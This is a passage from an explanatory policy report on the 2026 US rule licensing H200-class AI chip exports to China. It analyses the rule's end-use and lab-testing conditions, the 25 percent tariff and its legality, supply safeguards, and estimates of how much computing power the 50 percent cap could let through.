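If the buyer provides IaaS, the exporter must also verify, relying on the buyer where necessary, that the buyer and its IaaS customers meet three requirements. They must comply with the ban on military and listed users. They must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to end users the license does not cover. They must also not give a prohibited party remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

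These conditions were a new approach for BIS, which had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The January rule did not reverse that position, because BIS attached the conditions to a license the exporter already needed for the hardware. Morgan Lewis nevertheless called the conditions a significant departure and thought BIS might be reconsidering its policy. BIS partly changed that policy with its November 2026 rule on foreign data centers.

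The condition on model weights covers more models than the Biden administration's controls did. The AI Diffusion rule covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Paragraph (dd) has no such threshold or exemption, so it would cover even a small translation model that a student trained on one rented H200.

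Anyone can download published weights, including people not named in any license. Read literally, the condition would therefore stop the Shenzhen company and its IaaS customers from releasing open-weight models trained on these chips, unless BIS agreed. This would seriously restrict Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers, which regularly publish their models' weights. BIS does not discuss open-weight models in the rule, and it may not have intended this result.

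The restriction also has a large gap because it applies only if the buyer or end user provides IaaS. A company that bought H200s only for its own use could train the same model and publish the weights without violating this condition, although BIS could add a similar condition to the license.

The wording on transfers is also ambiguous. BIS prohibits transfers to an end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". This could mean that a transfer needs both disclosure and authorization, or that either is enough. Flanagan and colleagues read it the second way, which seems more natural, since an approved license that names a recipient is itself an authorization.

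BIS does not define "algorithm" either. Developers train models, so the word presumably means a trained model. In that case, the condition could cover a public chatbot, and the Shenzhen company would have to keep army officers and Entity List companies such as Huawei from using it, even though they would have no access to the chips or the weights. An app that asks new users only for a phone number could hardly screen them out.

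These are the hardest conditions in the paragraph to check. An IaaS customer can copy a model's weights to another computer without the exporter or BIS knowing. Anyone can see that a model has been published, but publication does not reveal which chips the developer used.

### The laboratory test

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent testing lab must certify that the chips match the application.

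The testing lab must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country may control it. The lab may not hold a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, and it may not benefit from the export except through its fee. The regulation does not expressly address whether the exporter may own part of the lab. But BIS writes in the preamble that labs must be free of ties to manufacturers and suppliers, so it would probably reject such a lab.

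The exporter chooses the lab and gives BIS its name and address. The rule contains no procedure for approving labs in advance, but BIS may revoke a lab's qualification at any time and for any reason, by a letter to an exporter or a notice on its website. Exporters working with that lab then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another qualified lab. This gives exporters a reason to avoid a lab that BIS might distrust, even if that lab is cheaper or faster.

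BIS names four properties that the lab must be able to confirm: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. Each must be at or below the figure in the application, so a chip that is slower than described would pass. The exporter must also report peak power consumption, but it is not one of the four.

The regulation requires a review of "every shipment", but BIS says in the preamble that the lab may test a representative sample instead of every chip. BIS doesn't specify a sample size. If 1 percent of the 10,000 chips in the Shenzhen order exceeded the declared specifications, a random sample of 100 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance. An order of standard H200s from Nvidia's production lines is presumably unlikely to include such chips.

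The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its press release that the test would verify the chips' "performance and security". The rule does not mention a security test, and all four named properties concern speed or memory.

Mortlock and colleagues infer from the use of outside labs that BIS was not satisfied with companies' earlier self-certifications. If so, BIS chose to independently verify the part of the application that was already easiest to check, because the H200's specifications are public and customers around the world have the chip. The test cannot show who will use the chips, because an H200 meant for a hospital would produce the same results as one meant for a weapons laboratory. The testing lab also has no role after the shipment leaves.

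### Missing certifications and official discretion

An exporter that leaves out a certification can still avoid the presumption of denial by committing to submit "the certificate" before export. This makes sense for the lab test, because few exporters would want to import 10,000 chips, pay the 25 percent tariff and have the chips tested before knowing whether they would get a license.

However, BIS did not limit this option to the lab's certificate. Read broadly, it would let an exporter get case-by-case review by only promising to describe the KYC procedures and list the remote users later. Officials need that information to judge the buyer and could presumably refuse the license until they had it. In any case, the exporter must submit all the certifications through SNAP-R before the chips leave the United States.

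BIS can deny a license even when the exporter's paperwork is complete. It calls the new policy "discretionary", and Mortlock and colleagues expect decisions to depend on who the exporter, customer and end users are and on how BIS assesses national security. According to figures disclosed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

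Officials can also be more lenient than the rule suggests. An application without the certifications faces a presumption of denial, but officials could still approve it if they found sufficient reason. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the rule a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint, because the administration can change it at any time and can approve exports above the threshold.

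BIS expects 100 extra applications each year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, less than the 29.7 minutes BIS allows for its ordinary application form, and too little time to gather a buyer's know-your-customer procedures, security arrangements and list of remote users. ArentFox Schiff more realistically predicts licenses for exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

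### Liability for false certifications

The EAR prohibit companies from making false or misleading statements to BIS in a license application, directly or through someone else. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the civil penalty for each violation can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 10,000 H200s cost $30,000 each, the maximum civil penalty per violation would be $600 million. BIS can also revoke licenses and bar a company from exporting. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

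According to Morgan Lewis, an exporter that ships before submitting the lab's report to BIS could invalidate its license or face penalties.

These rules cover a false sales figure more clearly than a buyer's broken promise. Suppose the Shenzhen company rents H200s to a military research institute a year after delivery. The exporter's certification may have been accurate when it applied, and paragraph (dd) does not specify whether the exporter is liable for what the buyer did later. Under the EAR, however, statements in an application remain in effect, and the exporter must notify BIS if it learns of a material change. An exporter that discovered the rental and did not report it would probably be violating the regulations.

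An exporter that never found out would have a much better defense, especially against criminal charges. This gives companies some reason not to ask many questions after a sale, though the EAR treat deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters consider asking buyers to certify periodically that no prohibited user has had access to the chips or to models trained on them. The Shenzhen company would also be liable for any false information it supplied. American authorities would struggle to collect a fine from it in China, but BIS could put it on the Entity List and cut off its supply of American chips.

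## How does the 25 percent payment to the US government work, and is it lawful?

The 25 percent payment is an import tariff that President Trump imposed separately from the January rule. It is due when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) charges exporters nothing under the rule, which does not mention the 25 percent. No court is known to have ruled on whether the payment is lawful.

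### The tariff

Trump signed the tariff on January 14, 2026, in Proclamation 11002, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The tariff is 25 percent of the goods' value and took effect on January 15, the same day as the BIS rule.

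The tariff covers two narrow bands of total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives two chips as examples, and each band surrounds one of them.

| Measure | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Tariff, band around the H200 | Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 |
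| Tariff, band around the MI325X | Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 |

The tariff is much narrower than the BIS rule, although *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the two as applying to the same merchandise. An H20 meets the BIS limits but is not subject to the tariff, and the same would be true of half a B200. BIS could therefore approve chips on which the government collects nothing. CNAS assumes that officials will license only chips that are subject to the tariff.

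Importers owe no tariff on chips used in the United States for data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes this as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

Some importers may owe the duty on chips that are not bound for China, because the proclamation's annex defines a "U.S. data center" as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. A bank's 10-megawatt site would not meet that definition, so the bank would owe the duty on H200s it imported for the site unless another exemption applied. This may help the government's lawyers, because the legal arguments depend partly on whether anyone pays the tariff on chips that are not bound for China.

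### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

Suppose a Chinese company agrees to pay $30,000 for an H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the importer brings it into the United States and declares it to customs. If the declared value is also $30,000, the duty is $7,500, which would come to $75 million on the 10,000 chips for the company in Shenzhen. A laboratory then tests chips from the shipment, the exporter sends the results to BIS, and the chip leaves for China under its license.

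An importer that re-exports goods can ordinarily reclaim nearly all the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for these chips. Otherwise, the government would have to give back almost everything it collected.

The government's share may not be exactly 25 percent of the sale. Customs duties depend on the value of goods at import, which is usually the price the importer paid, not the resale price. If the importer bought a chip for $20,000 and sold it for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or a sixth of the final price. The tariff also covers products that contain such a chip, so an importer of finished servers would apparently owe 25 percent of the value of each server.

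The seller may try to pass the cost on to the buyer. To keep $30,000 after the duty, it would have to charge $40,000, assuming the declared value equals the sale price.

The 25 percent payment would not work if BIS let exporters ship H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, because American customs officers can collect a duty only on goods that enter the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS kept its presumption of denial for reexports and exports from abroad. BIS also requires the laboratory test to take place in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes a press report that it is "widely accepted" that the purpose of the American review is to let the government collect the payment. This is plausible because the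 test mostly confirms specifications that Nvidia already publishes.

An exporter might still be able to avoid the duty by using a laboratory inside a foreign trade zone, an area that counts as outside the country for customs duties. The duty applies to goods "entered for consumption", which roughly means released into the domestic market. Duty is ordinarily not owed on goods that pass through a zone and are then exported. The proclamation fixes the status of covered chips in these zones, but it provides for payment only when they enter for consumption. BIS would presumably refuse such an exporter a license, in which case the payment would depend more on licensing than on customs law.

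### How much money?

CNAS estimated in January that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the volume cap, which would bring in about $6.4 billion in duty at $7,500 a chip. By November, BIS had approved nearly 580,000 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). If all of those shipped, the duty would be about $4.4 billion, less than 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue.

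Actual receipts must have been far smaller, at least through the summer. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In late August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

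### The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025

The administration had tried a simpler version of this payment five months before it imposed the tariff. When it agreed to license Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, it expected 15 percent of the revenue from selling them in China, without a tariff or any other published legal instrument. TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle* cited reports that both companies had agreed to pay.

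Nvidia never paid the 15 percent, according to its general counsel, Tim Teter. He told House investigators under oath on December 2, 2026 that the company believed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the Constitution both barred fees on exports. Nvidia told investors that the government expected payment, according to Bardella (2026), a former congressional adviser's summary of the transcript in *THE AGENDA*. The payment would have been only about $9 million, based on roughly $60 million in H20 sales under those licenses. Whether AMD paid anything for the MI308 is not publicly known.

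Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the later H200 arrangement a workaround, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). ArentFox Schiff had already suggested in January that the tariff might be a way to collect the 25 percent without breaking ECRA's ban on license fees.

The rate came out of a negotiation. Cameron reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump started at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted. Teter testified that the president had asked how different percentages would affect sales, and that the reason given for the H200 charge was that more money should go to the Treasury. This testimony could matter in court because the main legal objections all depend on treating the tariff as the price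 of a license.

### The constitutional ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has interpreted this ban broadly. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany exported goods, and it twice barred the government from applying a marine insurance tax to policies for export shipments. In each case, the government had taxed something that exporters needed in order to export, and the Court treated that as a tax on exporting. A general tax, such as one on corporate income, is allowed even if the company paying it mostly exports.

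Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the chip tariff is in substance an unlawful tax on exports, wherever the government collects it. She says the tariff applies only because BIS makes exporters bring the chips through the United States. Dong is a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, an advocacy group.

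The defense of the payment is that it is an import duty. It is due when a chip enters the United States, so it would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China. The Congressional Research Service points out that some chips imported for American use might also be subject to it. If so, the chips subject to the duty and the chips exported to China would overlap but not be identical. The defense would be stronger if the government could show that importers had paid the duty on chips that stayed in the country.

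The Export Clause permits user fees, but the government could hardly defend the 25 percent charge as one. A user fee has to reasonably match the cost of the service it pays for. The duty on a $30,000 chip would be twice the duty on a $15,000 chip, even though officials do no more work on the more expensive one.

The 15 percent arrangement may have been safer under the Export Clause. The H20s could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, and some cases suggest that the clause protects only goods that leave from the United States, though the Supreme Court has not settled this. By routing the H200 through an American port, the administration could charge a customs duty, but it gave up that defense. Congress could not make the tariff lawful if it violated the clause, since the clause limits Congress too.

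### The ban on license fees

ECRA bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export license application. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court appears to have ruled on what this means.

Opponents emphasize the words "in connection with". Trump announced the sales and the 25 percent together, and his administration put the tariff and the BIS rule into effect on the same day. Dong argues that the government simply moved the collection point from BIS to customs, and so did indirectly what Congress had forbidden it to do directly.

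The government can answer that BIS receives no money and that customs would charge the importer even if BIS had never seen an application. It could also read the ban as covering only charges for handling an application, not charges on the export that follows. That reading fits the words "submission, processing, or consideration" fairly well. But it would let any administration charge any amount for a license as long as another agency collected the money, and Congress can hardly have intended that.

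### The limits of Section 232

Section 232 is the administration's strongest legal basis, because it clearly permits some charges on imports. In 1976, the Supreme Court held that a president may use Section 232 to impose license fees on imports. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled that an emergency powers law does not authorize tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

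It is unclear whether this tariff adjusts imports for the sake of national security. The Commerce Secretary's findings, as the proclamation summarizes them, concern American dependence on foreign chips. But Trump exempted most of the chips that Americans use and taxed chips that are in the country only for testing. Taxing an H200 that spends a few days in an American laboratory does not make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. The timing also raises doubts, because the Secretary sent Trump his report on December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25 percent payment. As of March 2026, the Commerce Department did not appear to have published the report.

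Supporters could respond that the tariff gives companies a reason to make their export chips in the United States, since chips made there would escape the duty. The proclamation also describes the tariff as the first phase of a plan that may include much broader semiconductor tariffs. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on such judgments, but they may be less likely to do so since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

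If Section 232 does not cover the tariff, the president has imposed a tax without authority from Congress, which alone has the power to tax. This objection was stronger against the 15 percent arrangement because the administration cited no tariff law for it.

### Who could sue?

The companies that pay the charge have the least reason to challenge it, because BIS could stop granting the licenses if Nvidia persuaded a court to strike it down.

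Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI companies, and American buyers whose orders might be delayed. But their harm comes mostly from the licenses rather than the payment. If a court canceled only the payment, Huawei would have to compete with the same American chips at a lower price. Dong responds that the licenses depend on the charge, because Trump's own statements suggest he would not have allowed the sales without the money, though a judge might not accept this.

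Chinese buyers have a more direct claim, because the charge may raise the price they pay, but they are unlikely to risk their supply by suing. Dong also suggests that states such as California could sue over lost tax on Nvidia's profits. The government would probably respond that Nvidia would have made no taxable profits on these sales without the arrangement.

ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual kind of lawsuit over agency decisions. But Dong argues that courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has violated a clear prohibition in a statute.

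In the only known lawsuit over the arrangement, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 to obtain its records on the payments (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They argue that ECRA forbids the government to require such payments, but they do not ask the court to stop the arrangement.

### Should a security control raise money?

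Even a lawful charge might be bad policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected to the 15 percent arrangement in 2025, saying, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to China's military, and if a chip wouldn't help the military, there is little security reason to control it or to charge for permission to export it.

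The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve licenses. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* notes that the 15 percent model let the United States benefit financially and directly from private companies' sales. With a 25 percent duty, officials who refuse a license for 10,000 H200s forgo about $75 million. Washington had also long refused to negotiate with Beijing over export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. That position is harder to defend to Beijing after Washington has negotiated with the seller over how much to pay for permission to export.

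The administration responds that it made the security decision on its merits. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's press release that controls should change with technology, and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump has said that his policy supports American jobs and manufacturing and benefits taxpayers. On this view, the H200 poses some risk, but not enough to rule out sales, and the country may as well be paid for accepting that risk.

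That position is coherent, but the charge works against the aim of keeping Chinese companies buying American chips. A 25 percent duty makes those chips more expensive or less profitable to sell, while Huawei pays nothing. The reasoning also isn't limited to the H200. When lawmakers asked about a hypothetical sale of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, Huang replied that the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 percent.

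## How many chips could the rule let through, and how much computing power is that?

The rule's volume cap probably lets American companies sell China between 800,000 and 1 million chips, nearly all of them H200s. That is about as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce in 2026, or as Nvidia produces in about two weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set two other supply conditions, which protect American customers' orders and the factory capacity needed to fill them. Officials who applied either condition strictly could stop sales well before they reached the cap.

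### Orders from American customers

An applicant must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, and that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would cause "any delay" for customers who want chips for use in the United States. This condition covers new orders as well as existing ones, so the applicant is promising to hold back chips from China if American demand later rises.

The protected orders include those for any of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits", not just H200s. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define these circuits by how they are made. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United* (2026), a think tank's study of the supply conditions, notes that they include gaming chips and server processors. If Nvidia used scarce memory for H200s bound for Shenzhen and therefore delivered Blackwell chips late to a data center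 in Texas, it would have broken its promise.

BIS takes "normal lead times" into account but does not define them. If American customers have been waiting a year for Blackwell chips, an exporter could argue that a year is now normal. The condition also does not cover American companies' orders for data centers abroad, although IFP thinks some of these might count if the data centers serve users in the United States.

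It is unclear whether selling H200s from stock would delay other customers' orders. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 of the chips in late 2025. According to IFP, sales of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. That suggests few American customers were waiting for them. But the median price of renting an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00, so there was still demand for using the chips.

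Whether a sale to China counts as a diversion may depend on the price. Nvidia was reportedly offering H200s to Chinese customers for about $27,000, when American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000 and some customers could get them for as little as $17,000. IFP would treat a sale to China as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price. This test is stricter than the rule, which protects orders from delay and so doesn't cover a customer who never placed an order because the price was too high.

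### Factory capacity

The applicant must also certify that making chips for China will not divert "global foundry capacity" from similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. A foundry makes chips designed by other companies, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips. The condition covers every company's chips, not just the applicant's. For example, it would count as a diversion if TSMC made Nvidia's chips for China with capacity that would otherwise have gone to Google's chips for American data centers. Nvidia would have little way of knowing this, so IFP suggests that BIS question TSMC and the memory makers directly.

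A new H200 requires a processed silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to the memory. All three were scarce at the start of 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer wafers was three times its capacity. The H200 uses an older process, but according to IFP, the two processes share 85 to 90 percent of their equipment. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire 2026 output, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that exporters cannot credibly meet the condition in such a market.

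The memory in H200s sold to China could instead be used in B200s for the United States. An H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 has eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast, IFP calculates that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

That is a worst case, because it assumes that the memory makers cannot increase output and that every stack would otherwise go into a B200 for an American customer. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, use a different type of memory, though SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both types with the same manufacturing process. There is some direct evidence of a trade-off. In March 2026, while Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to Rubin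 chips. Later that month, Nvidia said it was restarting H200 production.

Exporters may be able to use the words "foundry capacity" to get around the memory problem. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory mainly in their own factories, so an exporter could argue that a memory shortage is not a foundry shortage. Any resulting delay to American orders would still breach the other condition, however. Chips already in stock need no further capacity, so on a strict reading Nvidia could export the H200s it held in late 2025 but not the roughly 250,000 it reportedly made in early 2026.

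BIS has not published a method for deciding when capacity has been diverted. *AI chip components documentation*, from the research institute Epoch AI, offers one possible basis by converting chip sales into the wafers, memory and packaging the chips use. BIS evidently does not regard the shortages as a general bar to licenses, since it approved the more than 879,000 chips that the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed.

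### How the 50 percent cap works

In the preamble, BIS caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of the "total product shipped" to customers for use in the United States. The regulation instead compares total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips. It counts shipments for US use from the day the product first went to commercial customers until the day of the license application.

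For a single model the two versions give the same answer, because every chip has the same TPP. Suppose a company has shipped 100,000 chips with a TPP of 10,000 each to American users. Their combined TPP is 1 billion, so the company may export a combined TPP of 500 million, or 50,000 chips. The allowance then grows with American sales:

| Application date | Shipped to US users since launch | Total allowed to China | Already exported | Still available |
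|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| September | 160,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Following March | 160,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

Every two chips sold in the United States allow one more to go to China. Once Americans stop buying a model, its allowance stops growing but does not shrink, because the rule counts all shipments since launch, including chips that American customers have since retired.

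The two versions could produce different results if a company applied to export several models at once. Suppose it has sold Americans 100,000 fast chips with a TPP of 16,000, and now wants to sell China a slow chip with a TPP of 4,000 that no American has bought. If BIS pooled the models, the fast chips' allowance of 800 million TPP would cover 200,000 slow chips. If BIS treated each model separately, the slow chip would have no allowance. Separate treatment fits the regulation better, since the comparison is limited to "the same" commodities. It would leave almost no allowance for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China.

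### Does each exporter get its own allowance?

BIS does not specify whose exports count toward the 50 percent. If each application had its own cap, ten exporters could each apply to sell half as many H200s as Americans had received, and together send China five times the American total. That would defeat one purpose BIS gives in the preamble, to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The regulation also refers to the "aggregate" TPP exported to China or Macau, without limiting it to one seller.

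The rule therefore reads more naturally as setting one shared cap for each model, and both CNAS and IFP calculate the ceiling that way. ArentFox Schiff's client summary refers to the TPP of the commodities "to be exported", which could suggest that officials test each application separately.

It is hard for exporters to certify compliance with a shared cap. A server maker applying to sell H200s in China would not know how many chips Nvidia or another server maker had already exported. BIS could keep a running total, but the rule doesn't provide for one that applicants can consult.

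The cap also counts exports rather than licenses. If the allowance were 800,000 chips and none had yet been exported, three companies could each truthfully certify that their planned 400,000 would fit, although together they would exceed it by half. The distinction matters because few of the approved chips have reached China. BIS appears not to have needed to resolve this for the H200 yet, since Cameron reported nearly 580,000 approved units, fewer than the published estimates of the ceiling. But companies have asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, so approving every request would almost certainly exceed a shared cap.

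### Estimates of the real ceiling

Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes how many H200s or MI325Xs it has shipped to American users. CNAS and IFP both start from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. Both assume that nearly half were H200s, because large H200 shipments began only in 2024. They differ mainly on how many went to the United States.

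| | CNAS (January 2026) | IFP (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold worldwide | 2 million | About 2.1 million |
| Share used in the United States | 85% | 75% |
| H200s allowed to China | 850,000 | 787,500 |
| MI325Xs allowed to China | About 30,000 | 29,600 |

CNAS estimates the combined total for the H200 and MI325X at 890,000 "H200-equivalents", a unit it uses because an MI325X has about a third more computing power than an H200. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* also uses 890,000. IFP's total is about 817,000 chips, which it raises to a maximum of about 1 million in case sales were higher or more of the chips stayed in the United States.

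The estimates agree closely, but they depend on the same sales data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent confidence interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the figure of 2 million H200s were that uncertain, the allowance could be between 500,000 and 1.3 million. The uncertainty about the H200 could be larger or smaller than that, because the think tanks assumed the split between H100s and H200s.

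The share used in the United States is a smaller source of error. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That would make the American share of computing power outside China 80 percent, halfway between the CNAS and IFP assumptions.

New H200 sales are unlikely to raise the ceiling much. Even if all 23,000 Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025 were H200s, they would have added fewer than 10,000 chips to China's allowance. The ceiling could rise considerably if BIS also licensed older models such as the H100, which meets the technical limits. CNAS estimates the ceiling for all eligible chips at 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

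PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US China chip export fiasco* cites a Bloomberg report that officials have also considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, counting Nvidia's and AMD's together. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly told Nvidia they wanted twice as many. The January rule contains no such limit. Under a 75,000-chip limit, it would take at least 12 companies to use up an allowance of 850,000.

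### How the ceiling compares with what China and the United States have

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 has better memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so it counts as exactly one. An H20 counts as 0.15.

| | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ceiling under the 50 percent cap | 0.8 to 1.0 |
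| H200s approved by November 2026 | 0.58 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 |
| China's installed stock at the end of 2025 | About 2 |
| OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 | About 2 |
| Worldwide stock in January 2026 | More than 15 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 |

A cluster of 100,000 H200s running at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed would take about 15 days to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. The cap allows enough chips for at least eight such clusters.

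The House committee's total of 879,000 chips is harder to convert to H100-equivalents because it includes models other than the H200. If the roughly 300,000 non-H200 chips were all as weak as the H20, the total would equal about 620,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all as strong as the rule allows, it would equal about 980,000. Only about 30,000 of the non-H200 chips could be AMD MI325Xs without exceeding that model's own cap.

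**Chinese production.** In January, CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half the cap. In March, IFP wrote that exports at the cap would give China about four times what it could make itself. By September, Epoch AI was estimating Huawei's output alone at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the cap.

Memory accounts for part of the gap between these figures. Epoch AI counts chips that Huawei can build only with foreign high-bandwidth memory, which comes from smuggling and from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. It also counts 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, which use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Those would amount to roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of what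 the cap allows.

IAPS estimates that exports at the cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent, but this makes sense only against a low estimate of one year's Chinese production. Measured against Epoch AI's newer figure for Huawei, the increase would be about 100 percent. The true increase would be somewhat smaller, because other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, also make AI chips.

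**Installed computing power.** China's existing stock is harder to estimate because much of it was smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. But the 90 percent interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be much lower or higher. The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out smuggled chips and so understate China's holdings.

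ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two higher estimates. One analyst counted chips and computing power rented from Western cloud companies, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing power Chinese AI companies' work would require, and got 2.8 million. The second analyst says he or she relied on a good deal of guesswork and warns that both estimates may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Chips at the ceiling would add 30 to 50 percent to China's computing power, depending on whether the starting total is one of these or Epoch AI's.

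Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. Even the lower bound is not far below the ceiling for H200 sales.

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, or nearly 11 million. The rule's ceiling is therefore less than a tenth of those companies' holdings.

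Sources agree less on how the ceiling compares with a single AI company's computing power. CNAS wrote that it was nearly equal to OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025, but IFP puts OpenAI at about 2 million H200-equivalents, more than twice the ceiling. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have matched xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee as of March 2026. The ceiling would allow about three times that many.

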